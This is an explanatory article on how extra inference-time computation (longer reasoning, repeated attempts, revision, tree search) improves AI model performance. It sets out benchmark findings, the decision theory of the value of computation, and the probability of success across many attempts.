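# When Extra Inference-Time Search Helps an AI Model, and What That Means for Oversight by Weaker Models

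## What inference-time search is and how its benefit is measured

In inference-time search, a trained AI model uses extra computation to produce, extend or compare candidate answers before giving a final one. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try the same problem many times and return one result. A chess program can examine more lines of play before it moves. Some models improve a great deal with extra search and others hardly at all, and the same model can improve on one task and get worse on another. These differences matter commercially because the computation costs money. They also matter for AI safety because several proposals for supervising very capable models give a weaker model extra computation and have it check the stronger model's work.

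### Five ways to spend more on one bug

For example, a model might be asked to fix a bug in an open-source program. It receives the code and a user's description of the bug, and must write a patch, a change to the code that removes the bug. The project has a test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the code and check whether it behaves correctly. When it uses the least compute, the model reads a file or two, writes a patch and stops.

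The simplest way to use more compute at inference time is to let the model work longer. It can reason at greater length, run the code, read the error message and open another file. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained models to fix software bugs, raised the limit on such turns from 25 to 150, and its stronger model then fixed 61.4% of the bugs it was given.

Or the model can start from scratch several times. A language model's output is partly random, so eight runs usually give eight different patches. Each patch is an attempt, meaning one candidate solution, and something then has to pick among them.

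In revision, the model criticises a single patch it has written and then rewrites it, which can make the patch better or worse. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the change in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. As p rises, revision has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. For example, a model that starts out right 80% of the time, fixes a fifth of its wrong answers and spoils one in twenty of its right ones is still right 80% of the time after revision.

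Tree search keeps several partial solutions, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. SWE-Search, a tree search system for fixing software bugs, uses a separate agent to estimate the quality of each partial solution. *SWE-Replay* (2026) argues that such estimates are often overconfident, which would lead the search to drop the wrong solutions.

Finally, several agents can share the job, with one model assigning parts of it to copies of itself or to smaller models. Anthropic's strongest generally available model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. But adding agents doesn't necessarily improve the answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) expected the four-agent "Ultra" setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to score about the same as its highest single-agent setting, because the extra agents mostly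 make the work faster.

*More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, sets out a simpler distinction underlying these five methods, between serial and parallel computation. Serial computation is one long run in which each step can build on the last and correct it. Parallel computation is several shorter runs that don't share information. Revision is serial, independent attempts are parallel, and tree search combines the two.

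Neither parallel nor sequential search is better in general. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel attempts did better in mathematics and coding, mainly because a model that continues from its own earlier attempts explores fewer different solutions. But on long step-by-step tasks, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a majority vote over many short answers did much worse than one written-out chain of reasoning with the same token count. Results can differ even between similar tasks. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick attempts with one attempt that included reasoning, on sets of coding exercises. On one set, the two were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, and the quick attempts used less than half the time and energy. On another, the single reasoned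 attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and faster.

For bug fixing, it seems best to give the model more turns first and then more attempts. *SWE-Lego* (2026) varied both and found that extra turns helped most at first. The gains stopped at around 100 to 140 turns, because by then the model had either fixed the bug or hit a problem that more turns would not solve. After that, it helped more to make new attempts and have a trained model choose among them.

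### Tokens, training compute and effort settings

The amount of inference-time search is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads or writes in one step. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives its length as roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Many models write reasoning tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI bills these as output, so a user can be billed for thousands of tokens to get a one-line answer.

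Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it answers a question. Training compute is used once, to produce the model. Both raise performance, and each can partly substitute for the other, as *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues from benchmark data.

Users of 2026 models encounter inference compute mostly as a setting called reasoning effort. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI has a similar scale, which on some models goes down to "none". Anthropic calls the effort level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. According to Anthropic, lower effort cuts the time spent planning, exploring options and verifying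 the work. Effort therefore mainly controls how much serial computation the model does. OpenAI also sells a separate "pro" mode, which does more work at any given effort level, and it charges for all of that work.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *GPT-6 Astra*, ran that OpenAI model at every level on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems):

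| Effort level | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3.1 |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| high | 55 | 8.0 |
| xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| max | 57 | 19.2 |

The first three and a half extra minutes added nine points, and the last ten or so added two. Anthropic similarly advises that, for Claude Fable 5.2, high effort achieves most of the gain and max effort often adds little for its price.

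### Producing attempts and judging them

Every form of search needs something that produces attempts and a checker that judges them. The checker may be a test suite, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, another model, a person, or the same model rereading its own work. In a long chain of reasoning, the two parts are hard to separate because the model writes a line and, a few lines later, keeps or abandons it. When the attempts are independent, the two parts are separate, so researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed.

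*SWE-RL* (2025) did this for bug fixing, using model-written tests as part of the checker. With 30 tests, going from 20 attempts to 160 raised the share of bugs fixed from 33.6% to 40.0%, and another 340 attempts added one percentage point. With 500 attempts, adding tests raised the share from 38.8% to 41.0%, with no further gain beyond about 20 tests.

Outside information can take the place of a checker. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench, where a model works at a command line and can test its work by running it, the feedback made no statistically significant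 difference. This is likely because the model could already do much of the checking itself.

The split between producing and judging gives two measures of success. Coverage, which many papers write as pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The other measure is the probability that the attempt finally selected is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that repeated attempts by an openly available model raised coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, from 15.9% to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But coverage counts a bug as solved if any attempt produces a correct patch, and the person who reported the bug wants one patch. Solving 56% of the bugs in practice would require a checker that always picked a correct patch when there was one.

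*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark whose final tests the model never sees. One attempt per task fixed 67.0% of the bugs. With eight attempts, at least one patch was correct for 79.0%. A checker made of model calls, which first threw out bad patches and then compared the rest in pairs, chose a correct patch for 76.4%. Coverage therefore rose by 12 points and the accuracy of the final answer by 9.4 points, a little over three-quarters of the possible gain.

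The next improvement would have to come from producing correct patches for more of the bugs. A perfect checker could have added only 2.6 points more, because the model had produced no correct patch for most of the bugs that remained. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage by just 0.2 points.

Coverage can rise even while the submitted answers get worse. Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5, an inexpensive reasoning model, 100 programming problems. A single attempt solved 66. Three attempts included a correct program for 88, but when the model read its own three programs and picked one, it submitted a correct program for only 55. They calculate final accuracy as coverage times conversion, where conversion is the share of covered problems for which the model submits a correct attempt. Here that is 0.88 × 0.625 = 0.55. In 27 of the 33 covered problems that the model lost, the selection step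 returned no valid choice. Reporting only that accuracy fell with more compute would hide both the gain in coverage and the fairly fixable cause of most of the loss.

### Reading a score-against-compute curve

Researchers usually plot the benefit of search as a curve, with the score on the vertical axis and tokens or dollars on the horizontal axis. McFadyen and colleagues built theirs from runs of up to 100 million tokens. For each run, they recorded the token count at which the model first submitted a correct answer. The height of the curve at a given budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget.

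Such a curve never falls, because a run counts as a success once any submission is right, even if the model cannot tell which one. The curve is therefore closer to a measure of coverage than of the final answer's accuracy. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

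The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. These results form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although each doubling requires as many additional tokens as the entire previous budget.

The slope of the curve, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, is more informative than the raw gain. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the score at half the largest budget from the score at the largest budget, then dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3. If the last doubling raises a model's score from 50% to 53%, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase. They describe a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth, meaning a plateau.

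Raw gains can mislead because they depend on how much the budget grew. On TerminalBench, going from about 7.3 million tokens, the upper end of the usual budgets, to 10 million added only 1.3 points. The budget had grown by little more than a third, so the slope was roughly 9 points per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving when the test stopped. On SWE-Bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark, nearly doubling the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points, a slope of about 1.

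A performance curve can flatten for several reasons. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. A curve may also flatten because the testers limited the time or number of turns. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

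Comparisons also depend on whether inference is measured in tokens, dollars or time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same on its index at maximum effort, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63. Eight attempts run in parallel use about eight times as many tokens as one, but may take hardly any longer.

Suppose a model has tried eight times to fix a bug without success, and some money is left. The money could pay for a ninth attempt, a better checker, or one attempt by a stronger model. The choice depends on how much each option is expected to improve the submitted patch, minus its cost. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of computation, and it varies with the model, the task and the price.

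## The value of a computation

A decision-maker who knew the value of every possible next computation, minus the value of the time and resources it would use, would know which one to do and when to stop. The theory came out of decision analysis in the 1960s and applies equally to a person, a chess program and a language model.

### From buying information to buying thought

An oil company can pay for a seismic survey before it decides where to drill. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how to calculate what such information is worth. The survey's value is the expected value of the best choice after each possible result, averaged over the results, minus the expected value of the best choice without the survey. Two years later James Matheson used the same method to value calculations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it for controlling search in chess,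 as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2012).

The result of a calculation, unlike that of a survey, already follows from what the decision-maker knows. But until someone does the calculation, its result is as uncertain as a survey's and can change the choice in the same way. On this basis, Good distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the time and resources that thinking uses, from Type II rationality, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

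In the 1980s researchers began to build this into programs. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Her heart may stop if she is in respiratory failure and nobody acts, but using the ventilator when she isn't may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The right advice depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, and the program has to calculate that probability from a network of 37 medical variables while the patient waits.

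The program kept an upper and a lower limit for the probability, and in a typical case the gap between them halved every 36 seconds. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected gain from narrowing the gap further, minus the harm done by the delay. The program should stop and give its advice as soon as this value is no longer positive. In sample cases, the estimate crossed the treatment threshold well before the calculation finished.

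Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to single steps of a search. They used the term metareasoning for deciding which computations to do and when to stop. Their rule is to keep doing the computation with the highest expected net value, and to act once no computation has a positive expected net value. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they tested it at the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but theirs won while examining far fewer. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes a refined version that won six of eight games against an alpha-beta program searching six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined about 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but a sixtyfold difference in search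 is unlikely to be due to luck.

### Options, evidence and a price

In Hay and colleagues' statement of the problem, an agent (any person or program that makes decisions) must choose one of several options. Option i has a utility Uᵢ, which the agent doesn't know exactly. The agent can do computations, such as simulating what would happen if it chose an option. Each computation gives evidence about the utilities but subtracts c from the agent's final utility. At every point the agent either runs another computation or stops and takes the option that currently looks best.

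Write μᵢ for the expected utility of option i, given all the results so far. The net value of a policy for computing and stopping is then

V = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − cN ]

where N is the number of computations the agent makes before it stops, and the μᵢ are its estimates at that moment. N is random because the agent may stop early after clear results and continue after confusing ones. Only the option finally chosen adds to the value. A simulation of a terrible option costs c, the same as a simulation of a good one, and the agent does not suffer the terrible outcome.

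The formula leads to a limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile. Perfect information would let the agent pick the truly best option every time, for an expected utility of E[maxᵢ Uᵢ]. Without any computation it gets maxᵢ μᵢ. The difference between the two is the value of perfect information, and no amount of computing can gain more than this. Since the best policy must do at least as well as stopping at once, its expected spending on computation, c times the expected number of computations, can't exceed that gain. So

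E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

This limits only the average number of simulations. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Simulated successes and failures of the uncertain option may keep cancelling out, returning the agent to its initial beliefs. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the best policy continues whenever this happens, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy still eventually stops with probability one.

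This problem resembles the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. UCB1, a popular rule for this, picks the machine with the highest sum of its average payout so far and a bonus that is larger for machines tried less often. Many game-playing programs have used UCB1 to choose which move to simulate next. But UCB1 avoids options with low estimates because a gambler loses real money on a bad machine. This caution is misplaced in simulation, where a loss does no more harm than a win. UCB1 also has no rule for stopping, because the gambler in a bandit problem never has to stop and make a final choice.

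A further difficulty is that UCB1 scores each option mostly on its own record, while the value of examining an option depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give an example with a risky option, worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and a steadier one, worth either 0.25 or 1.75. The two values in each pair are equally likely, and finding out either option's true value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If there is also a third option with a known value of 0, the agent should examine the risky option first, for an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 if it starts with the steadier one. If the third option is worth 1 and the other two are unchanged, the agent should start with the steadier one, for 1.20 compared with 1.14.

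In tests with 25 options and fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, UCB1 always did considerably worse than rules based on the value of information.

### A worked example

Suppose a program must choose between two options. The known option succeeds half the time, so it is worth 0.5. The unknown option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its expected value is also 0.5. The program can simulate the unknown option, and each simulation has the same chance of success as the option itself.

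After s successes in n simulations, the program's best estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A single simulation therefore moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 if it succeeds, or to 1/3 if it fails. The program then takes the unknown option, worth 2/3, after a success, and the known option, worth 1/2, after a failure. The two results are equally likely, so the expected value of its choice is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.583, compared with 0.5 without the simulation. The simulation is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than the difference, 0.083.

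The same calculation for larger numbers of simulations gives:

| Simulations | Expected value of the choice | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.007 |
| No limit | 0.625 | – |

Perfect information is worth 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.01, the bound on the average number of simulations is 0.125/0.01 = 12.5.

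In this example, the number of simulations worth running also has an upper limit. One more simulation is worth most when the two options look equally good. Even then, after n simulations, it adds only 0.25/(n + 3), because one result moves the program's estimate less when the program already has more evidence. At n = 22 this maximum is exactly 0.01, and it keeps falling as n grows. If each simulation lowers utility by c = 0.01, the best policy therefore makes at most 22 simulations.

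That limit is loose, but working backwards from it one state at a time gives the exact best policy. The program should stop as soon as successes and failures differ by two, or after five simulations at the latest. This policy runs 2.8 simulations on average and has a net value of 0.577.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Working backwards is practical only for small problems, so most programs have instead valued each computation as though it were the last one before acting. Decision theorists call this the one-step or myopic estimate. In the example, it gives the right value for the first simulation, 0.083, but then goes wrong. After one failure, the unknown option's estimated chance of success is 1/3, and a success would only bring it back to 1/2, level with the known option. After one success, a failure would also bring it back to 1/2. The next result alone can't improve the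 choice in either case, so the one-step estimate is zero and the program stops after exactly one simulation, even if each simulation takes almost no compute.

At c = 0.01 the mistake is small, because stopping after one simulation has a net value of 0.573 and the best policy has 0.577. The mistake grows as c falls. When c is near zero, the program could get close to 0.625, but the one-step rule leaves it at 0.583.

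Suppose that each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the final payoff, and that a program that looks more than one simulation ahead has seen one success and three failures. Its estimate for the unknown option is 2/6. One more success would raise the estimate to 3/7, and two would raise it to exactly one half. Only three successes in a row would change the choice, by raising the estimate to 5/9. This has a 1 in 14 chance of happening and would improve the choice by 1/18, so the expected gain is about 0.004. Because the program can stop at the first failure, it would run only about 1.5 simulations on average, which would subtract 0.0015. It should therefore continue, even though the one-step estimate is again zero. If each simulation subtracted 0.01 instead, it should stop.

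Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. Whenever it calls for another computation, so does the best policy. Its decision to stop is reliable only if it would also stop in every state that the agent could reach from there. The limit of 22 comes from this condition. In their experiments with 25 options, the rule's performance levelled off as the penalty for each computation shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change the choice.

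One improvement is to let the agent plan any number of computations, as long as they all concern the same option. Hay and colleagues call this the blinkered policy, and it did best of the rules they compared on the 25-option problem. It requires each computation to be informative about only one option. Planning doesn't meet this requirement, because one fact about an early step can affect many plans.

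*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) starts from two quantities that are easy to calculate, the one-step value and the value of perfect information. If more computation never makes the expected decision worse, these are lower and upper bounds on the gain from computing once and then continuing sensibly. In the example above, after a first failure, the one-step value is 0 and the value of perfect information is 0.042. The best policy at c = 0.01 gains 0.021 from that point before costs, about halfway between the two bounds.

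The true value's position in this range varies from problem to problem, so Callaway and colleagues have a program learn to estimate it through practice. The program takes a weighted average of the one-step value, the value of perfect information, and the value of perfect information about only the unknowns the computation bears on. It then subtracts a multiple of the penalty for the computation, to allow for later computations. An optimisation procedure tries different weights over many practice decisions and keeps those that yield the most reward.

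They tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the program only had to decide when to stop gathering evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. The learned rule was never more than about 5% below the best possible policy, and it did 20% better than the one-step rule on average. When the program had to divide its simulations among two to five options, the learned rule scored 0.654, against 0.660 for the best policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule. A program that always used its whole budget scored 0.20, so computing too much was much worse than computing too little. In the last problem, planning a route through a branching tree, the learned rule earned 0.392 per step and the one-step rule 0.307, while computing everything lost 1.74.

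The weights also show when looking further ahead matters. With a penalty of 0.1 per computation, the one-step value predicted the true value perfectly, because a second computation was rarely worth the penalty. At 0.001, the value of perfect information was the better guide. One-step reasoning is therefore least reliable when the penalty per computation is small, and for a language model the penalty for generating one token is very small compared with the stakes of most decisions that depend on it.

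### When a computation pays

Under the net-value formula, a computation is worthwhile only if it can change the decision, its evidence correlates with the truth, and the stakes are high enough to justify the resources it uses.

That a computation must be able to change the decision follows from how a consistent agent updates its beliefs. Results may raise or lower its estimate for an option, but on average they leave the estimate where it was, because otherwise the agent should have adjusted it already. If the same option stays on top whatever the result, the expected value of the choice is exactly what it was before, and the agent has lost c. Russell writes the gain from examining a rival to the current best move as

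∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

where α is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's value after the computation. Only the part of the distribution above α counts. A rival that can't rise above α isn't worth examining, however uncertain its value may be. The Othello program used this to discard whole branches of the game without looking at them.

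The case of one success and three failures shows that the condition applies to sequences of computations, because a computation that can't change anything alone may still be the first of three that together can change something.

For a language model fixing a bug, the options are the patches it has written, and running a test is a computation. If one patch has passed 19 tests and the next best has passed 12, a twentieth test can't change which patch comes first. This is probably why *SWE-RL* found no further gain beyond about 20 tests. Writing another patch adds an option, whereas Hay and colleagues assume a fixed list, but the same reasoning applies. The new patch is worth having only if it could turn out better than the best one so far and the checker would then choose it.

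A computation's result can change the decision and still be useless if it is unrelated to which option is better. Suppose that in the worked example the simulator reports the wrong result with probability e, and the program knows this. A reported success then raises the estimate to 2/3 − e/3, and the value of one simulation falls from 1/12 to (1 − 2e)/12. If one report in four is wrong, the value halves to about 0.042. At e = ½, the report is no more informative than a coin toss, and its value is zero. Running more simulations can make up for random errors, though it takes more computation, but it doesn't help with errors that recur each time, such as those from a test suite that never exercises the broken part of the code.

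The gain from a computation scales with the value of the decision, but the cost usually doesn't. In the example, the first simulation adds 8.3% of the value of a success, which is about 8 cents if a success is worth $1 and $83 if it is worth $1,000. A simulation that costs 50 cents is therefore worth running only in the second case. If the value of perfect information is below the cost of a single computation, the agent should act at once.

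Sometimes delay reduces the value of a computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a result whose quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), while each second of waiting subtracts c from its value. The agent should stop when quality is rising by only c per second, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, it should think for 9.2 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If c doubles, it should think for only 2.2 seconds, and the net value drops to 0.02.

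An agent that computes for too long can do worse than one that acts immediately. In an example from the textbook section *Agent Design Space*, an agent should compute for about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, its answer has improved, but the delay has made it worth less than its first guess would have been at the start.

### Expected value and actual value

All these calculations use the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. *Do the Right Thing* (Russell and Wefald, 1991), as summarised in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), distinguishes an action's true utility from the agent's current estimate of it. The agent has to choose its computations using the estimate, because if it knew the true utilities it would have no reason to compute. Callaway and colleagues likewise score a program's final choice according to the program's beliefs, and note that this score matches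 the real outcome on average if the program's model is unbiased.

A small change to the worked example shows what happens with a biased model. Suppose the known option is worth 0.6 and the unknown option's true success rate is 0.5. The program treats its simulator as accurate, but a fault makes the simulator return a success every time. Before the first simulation, the program calculates an expected gain of 0.033 from running it. The simulator returns a success, the program's estimate rises to 0.67, and it switches to the unknown option. The switch actually loses 0.1, in addition to the compute used by the simulation. After ten simulations, the program's estimate is 0.92, so it still chooses the worse option, with much more confidence.

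The opposite error leads to too little computation. A program that is wrongly certain the unknown option succeeds half the time would calculate the value of perfect information as zero. It would therefore never simulate anything, and would miss the gain of 0.083 that a program with better-calibrated uncertainty would get.

For an agent with accurate beliefs, extra evidence can't lower the expected quality of its choice, though the improvement may not justify the time and compute. So if an AI model's answers get worse with more search, something is wrong with the estimates it uses to choose among them. The HealthBench runs of McFadyen and colleagues fit this description, since the models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Because estimates can be wrong, the upper and lower limits used by Callaway and colleagues hold only for the value the agent expects. With a faulty checker,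 the actual value of a computation can be negative even before subtracting the time and compute used.

Whether a model keeps reasoning is evidence about its training and, at most, about its estimate of the extra computation's value. To measure the actual value, researchers have to compare results with and without that computation, using a standard of correctness that the model's own errors don't affect.

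### The cost of deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If an agent should consider whether thinking is worth the effort before it thinks, it seems that it should also consider whether that consideration is worth the effort, and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, raised this problem in the 1950s and suspected that it had no solution.

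The difficulty is partly practical, because choosing the best computations is generally harder than the problem they are meant to help with, as *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) points out. Callaway and colleagues could calculate the best policy for planning in trees of up to 15 nodes, but the calculation for the next size up, 31 nodes, would have taken well over six hours.

One reply is that a rough answer may take little time to compute. Horvitz and Breese count metareasoning as a fixed amount of added time. In their example, applying the formula for the stopping time takes a hundredth of a second, and the thinking it controls takes 2 to 9 seconds. Deliberating about whether to apply the formula could save at most that hundredth of a second, so the agent has no reason to deliberate further. But this works only if someone has already measured how the answer improves with thinking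 time.

Callaway and colleagues tested the same reply on an imagined emergency in which a tornado will arrive in 24 hours and an official must decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits counts as twenty times as bad as evacuating one. A supercomputer can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time, and each run takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next city to simulate. Even when the researchers assumed 3.6 seconds per choice, the official had time for at most one fewer simulation, and the evacuation decisions were better than if the simulations had been spread evenly over the cities. This comparison leaves out the time spent learning the weights, which is reasonable if the rule will be used for many storms.

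Russell and Subramanian go further and give up the goal of thinking optimally about each decision. They ask instead which program, among all those a given machine can run, does best over the whole range of situations it will face. They call such a program bounded-optimal, even though it may misjudge how long to think in particular cases. The designer, or a training process, compares programs once, in advance. This ends the regress for the agent, which can run its program without first proving that it is the best one. The designer still has to decide how long to search for a better program, but can spread that effort over every decision the program will ever make.

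These replies seem good enough for most practical purposes, though they don't justify Good's Type II rationality as a standard for single decisions. They work best if the computations use much more compute than the rule that selects them, and if the agent meets the same kind of problem many times. They are weaker for new kinds of problem, where a learned rule may work badly. Callaway and colleagues also assume that the agent has an exact model of how likely each computation is to change its beliefs, and in what way. A program that draws simulations from a known distribution has such a model, but a language model partway through a chain of reasoning probably has no exact model of how likely the next thousand tokens are to change its answer.

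A language model can't practically run a separate calculation before every token to decide whether to continue, because the calculation would take more compute than the token. It has to learn a stopping rule during training instead. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a tree-search program when to stop, and some researchers now train language models with a reward that subtracts a penalty for the compute used in reasoning.

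## Making more attempts: why the gain depends on the model's success rate

Suppose a model makes several attempts at a problem and a perfect checker recognises any correct attempt. Another attempt then improves the final answer only if it is correct and all the others are wrong. The probability of this depends on the model's success rate.

### The coverage formula

Let each attempt succeed with probability p, regardless of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage is

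1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, making one more attempt after the first k raises its chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^k, the probability that the first k fail and the next succeeds. This gain is small when p is very low, because the new attempt will probably fail too, and when p is high, because an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 1 − p = kp, so the gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). A second attempt therefore helps most at a success rate of one in two, where it adds 25 percentage points, and a ninth helps most at one in nine, where it adds 4.3 points.

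Going from 1 attempt to 100 has these effects:

| Success rate per attempt | Coverage with 100 attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.4 |
| 2% | 86.7% | 84.7 |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 90.0 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 50.0 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 10.0 |

The largest possible gain is 94.5 percentage points, at a success rate of about 4.5%. The model in the first row becomes almost 100 times more likely to succeed but still fails 99% of the time.

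Current models show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues had models write two programs for each of 100 programming problems and kept the one that passed more of the problem's public examples. GLM-5 rose from 66% to 81%, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 91% to 97%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 99%. For those starting rates, the formula gives maximum gains of 22, 8 and 1 points. The actual gains were smaller, partly because the problems differ in difficulty and probably also because the public examples miss some errors.

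The coverage curve for a single problem is S-shaped when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If the success rate p is small, coverage after k attempts is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which is about 10% at k = 0.1/p, 63% at k = 1/p and 95% at k = 3/p. Doubling the attempts adds little below this range, because coverage is still very small, and little above it, because few failures remain. A model with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same coverage. If testers stop at 100 attempts, they may see only the flat start of the weaker model's curve and only the flat end of a very strong model's.

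The formula applies when the user fixes the number of attempts in advance. If the attempts come one at a time, the user can stop at the first success. A user who knows p should either continue until an attempt succeeds or never start, because a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Usually p is unknown, and each failure lowers the user's estimate of it. If all values of p were equally likely at the start, as in the earlier worked example, the estimated chance of success after k failures is 1/(k + 2), or one in ten after eight. If a bug fix is worth $20 and an attempt costs $1, the expected value of the next attempt falls to its cost after 18 failures. The user only needs to consider the next attempt when deciding whether to stop, because another failure can only lower the estimate.

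### Benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems

A model's success rate varies from problem to problem within a benchmark. *Large Language Monkeys*, the 2024 study of repeated attempts, drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, and 250 per software bug. Some of the smallest models gained the most. On 128 competition mathematics problems, the share of problems solved by Pythia-160M, a tiny open model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On 140 programming problems, the share solved by Google's small Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, or about ten problems. The eight Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 1.4 million attempts each. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

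To get coverage for smaller k from the same data, they calculated how often k attempts picked at random from the full set would include a correct one. For example, if one of ten attempts was correct, a random five would include it half the time. Putting the estimated success rate of 10% into the coverage formula would instead give 41%, because this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

If Pythia-160M had succeeded 0.27% of the time on every mathematics problem, it would have reached 57% coverage after about 310 attempts, and nearly 100% long before 10,000. It needed far more attempts because its successes were concentrated on the easier problems. Each problem has its own S-curve, with most of the rise at around 1/p attempts, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. Averaging curves with different values of p produces a long, gentle slope.

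Suppose, for instance, that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by about the same factor. On a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially, by the same factor with each additional attempt, so if p = 0.5, ten attempts reduce it to 0.1%.

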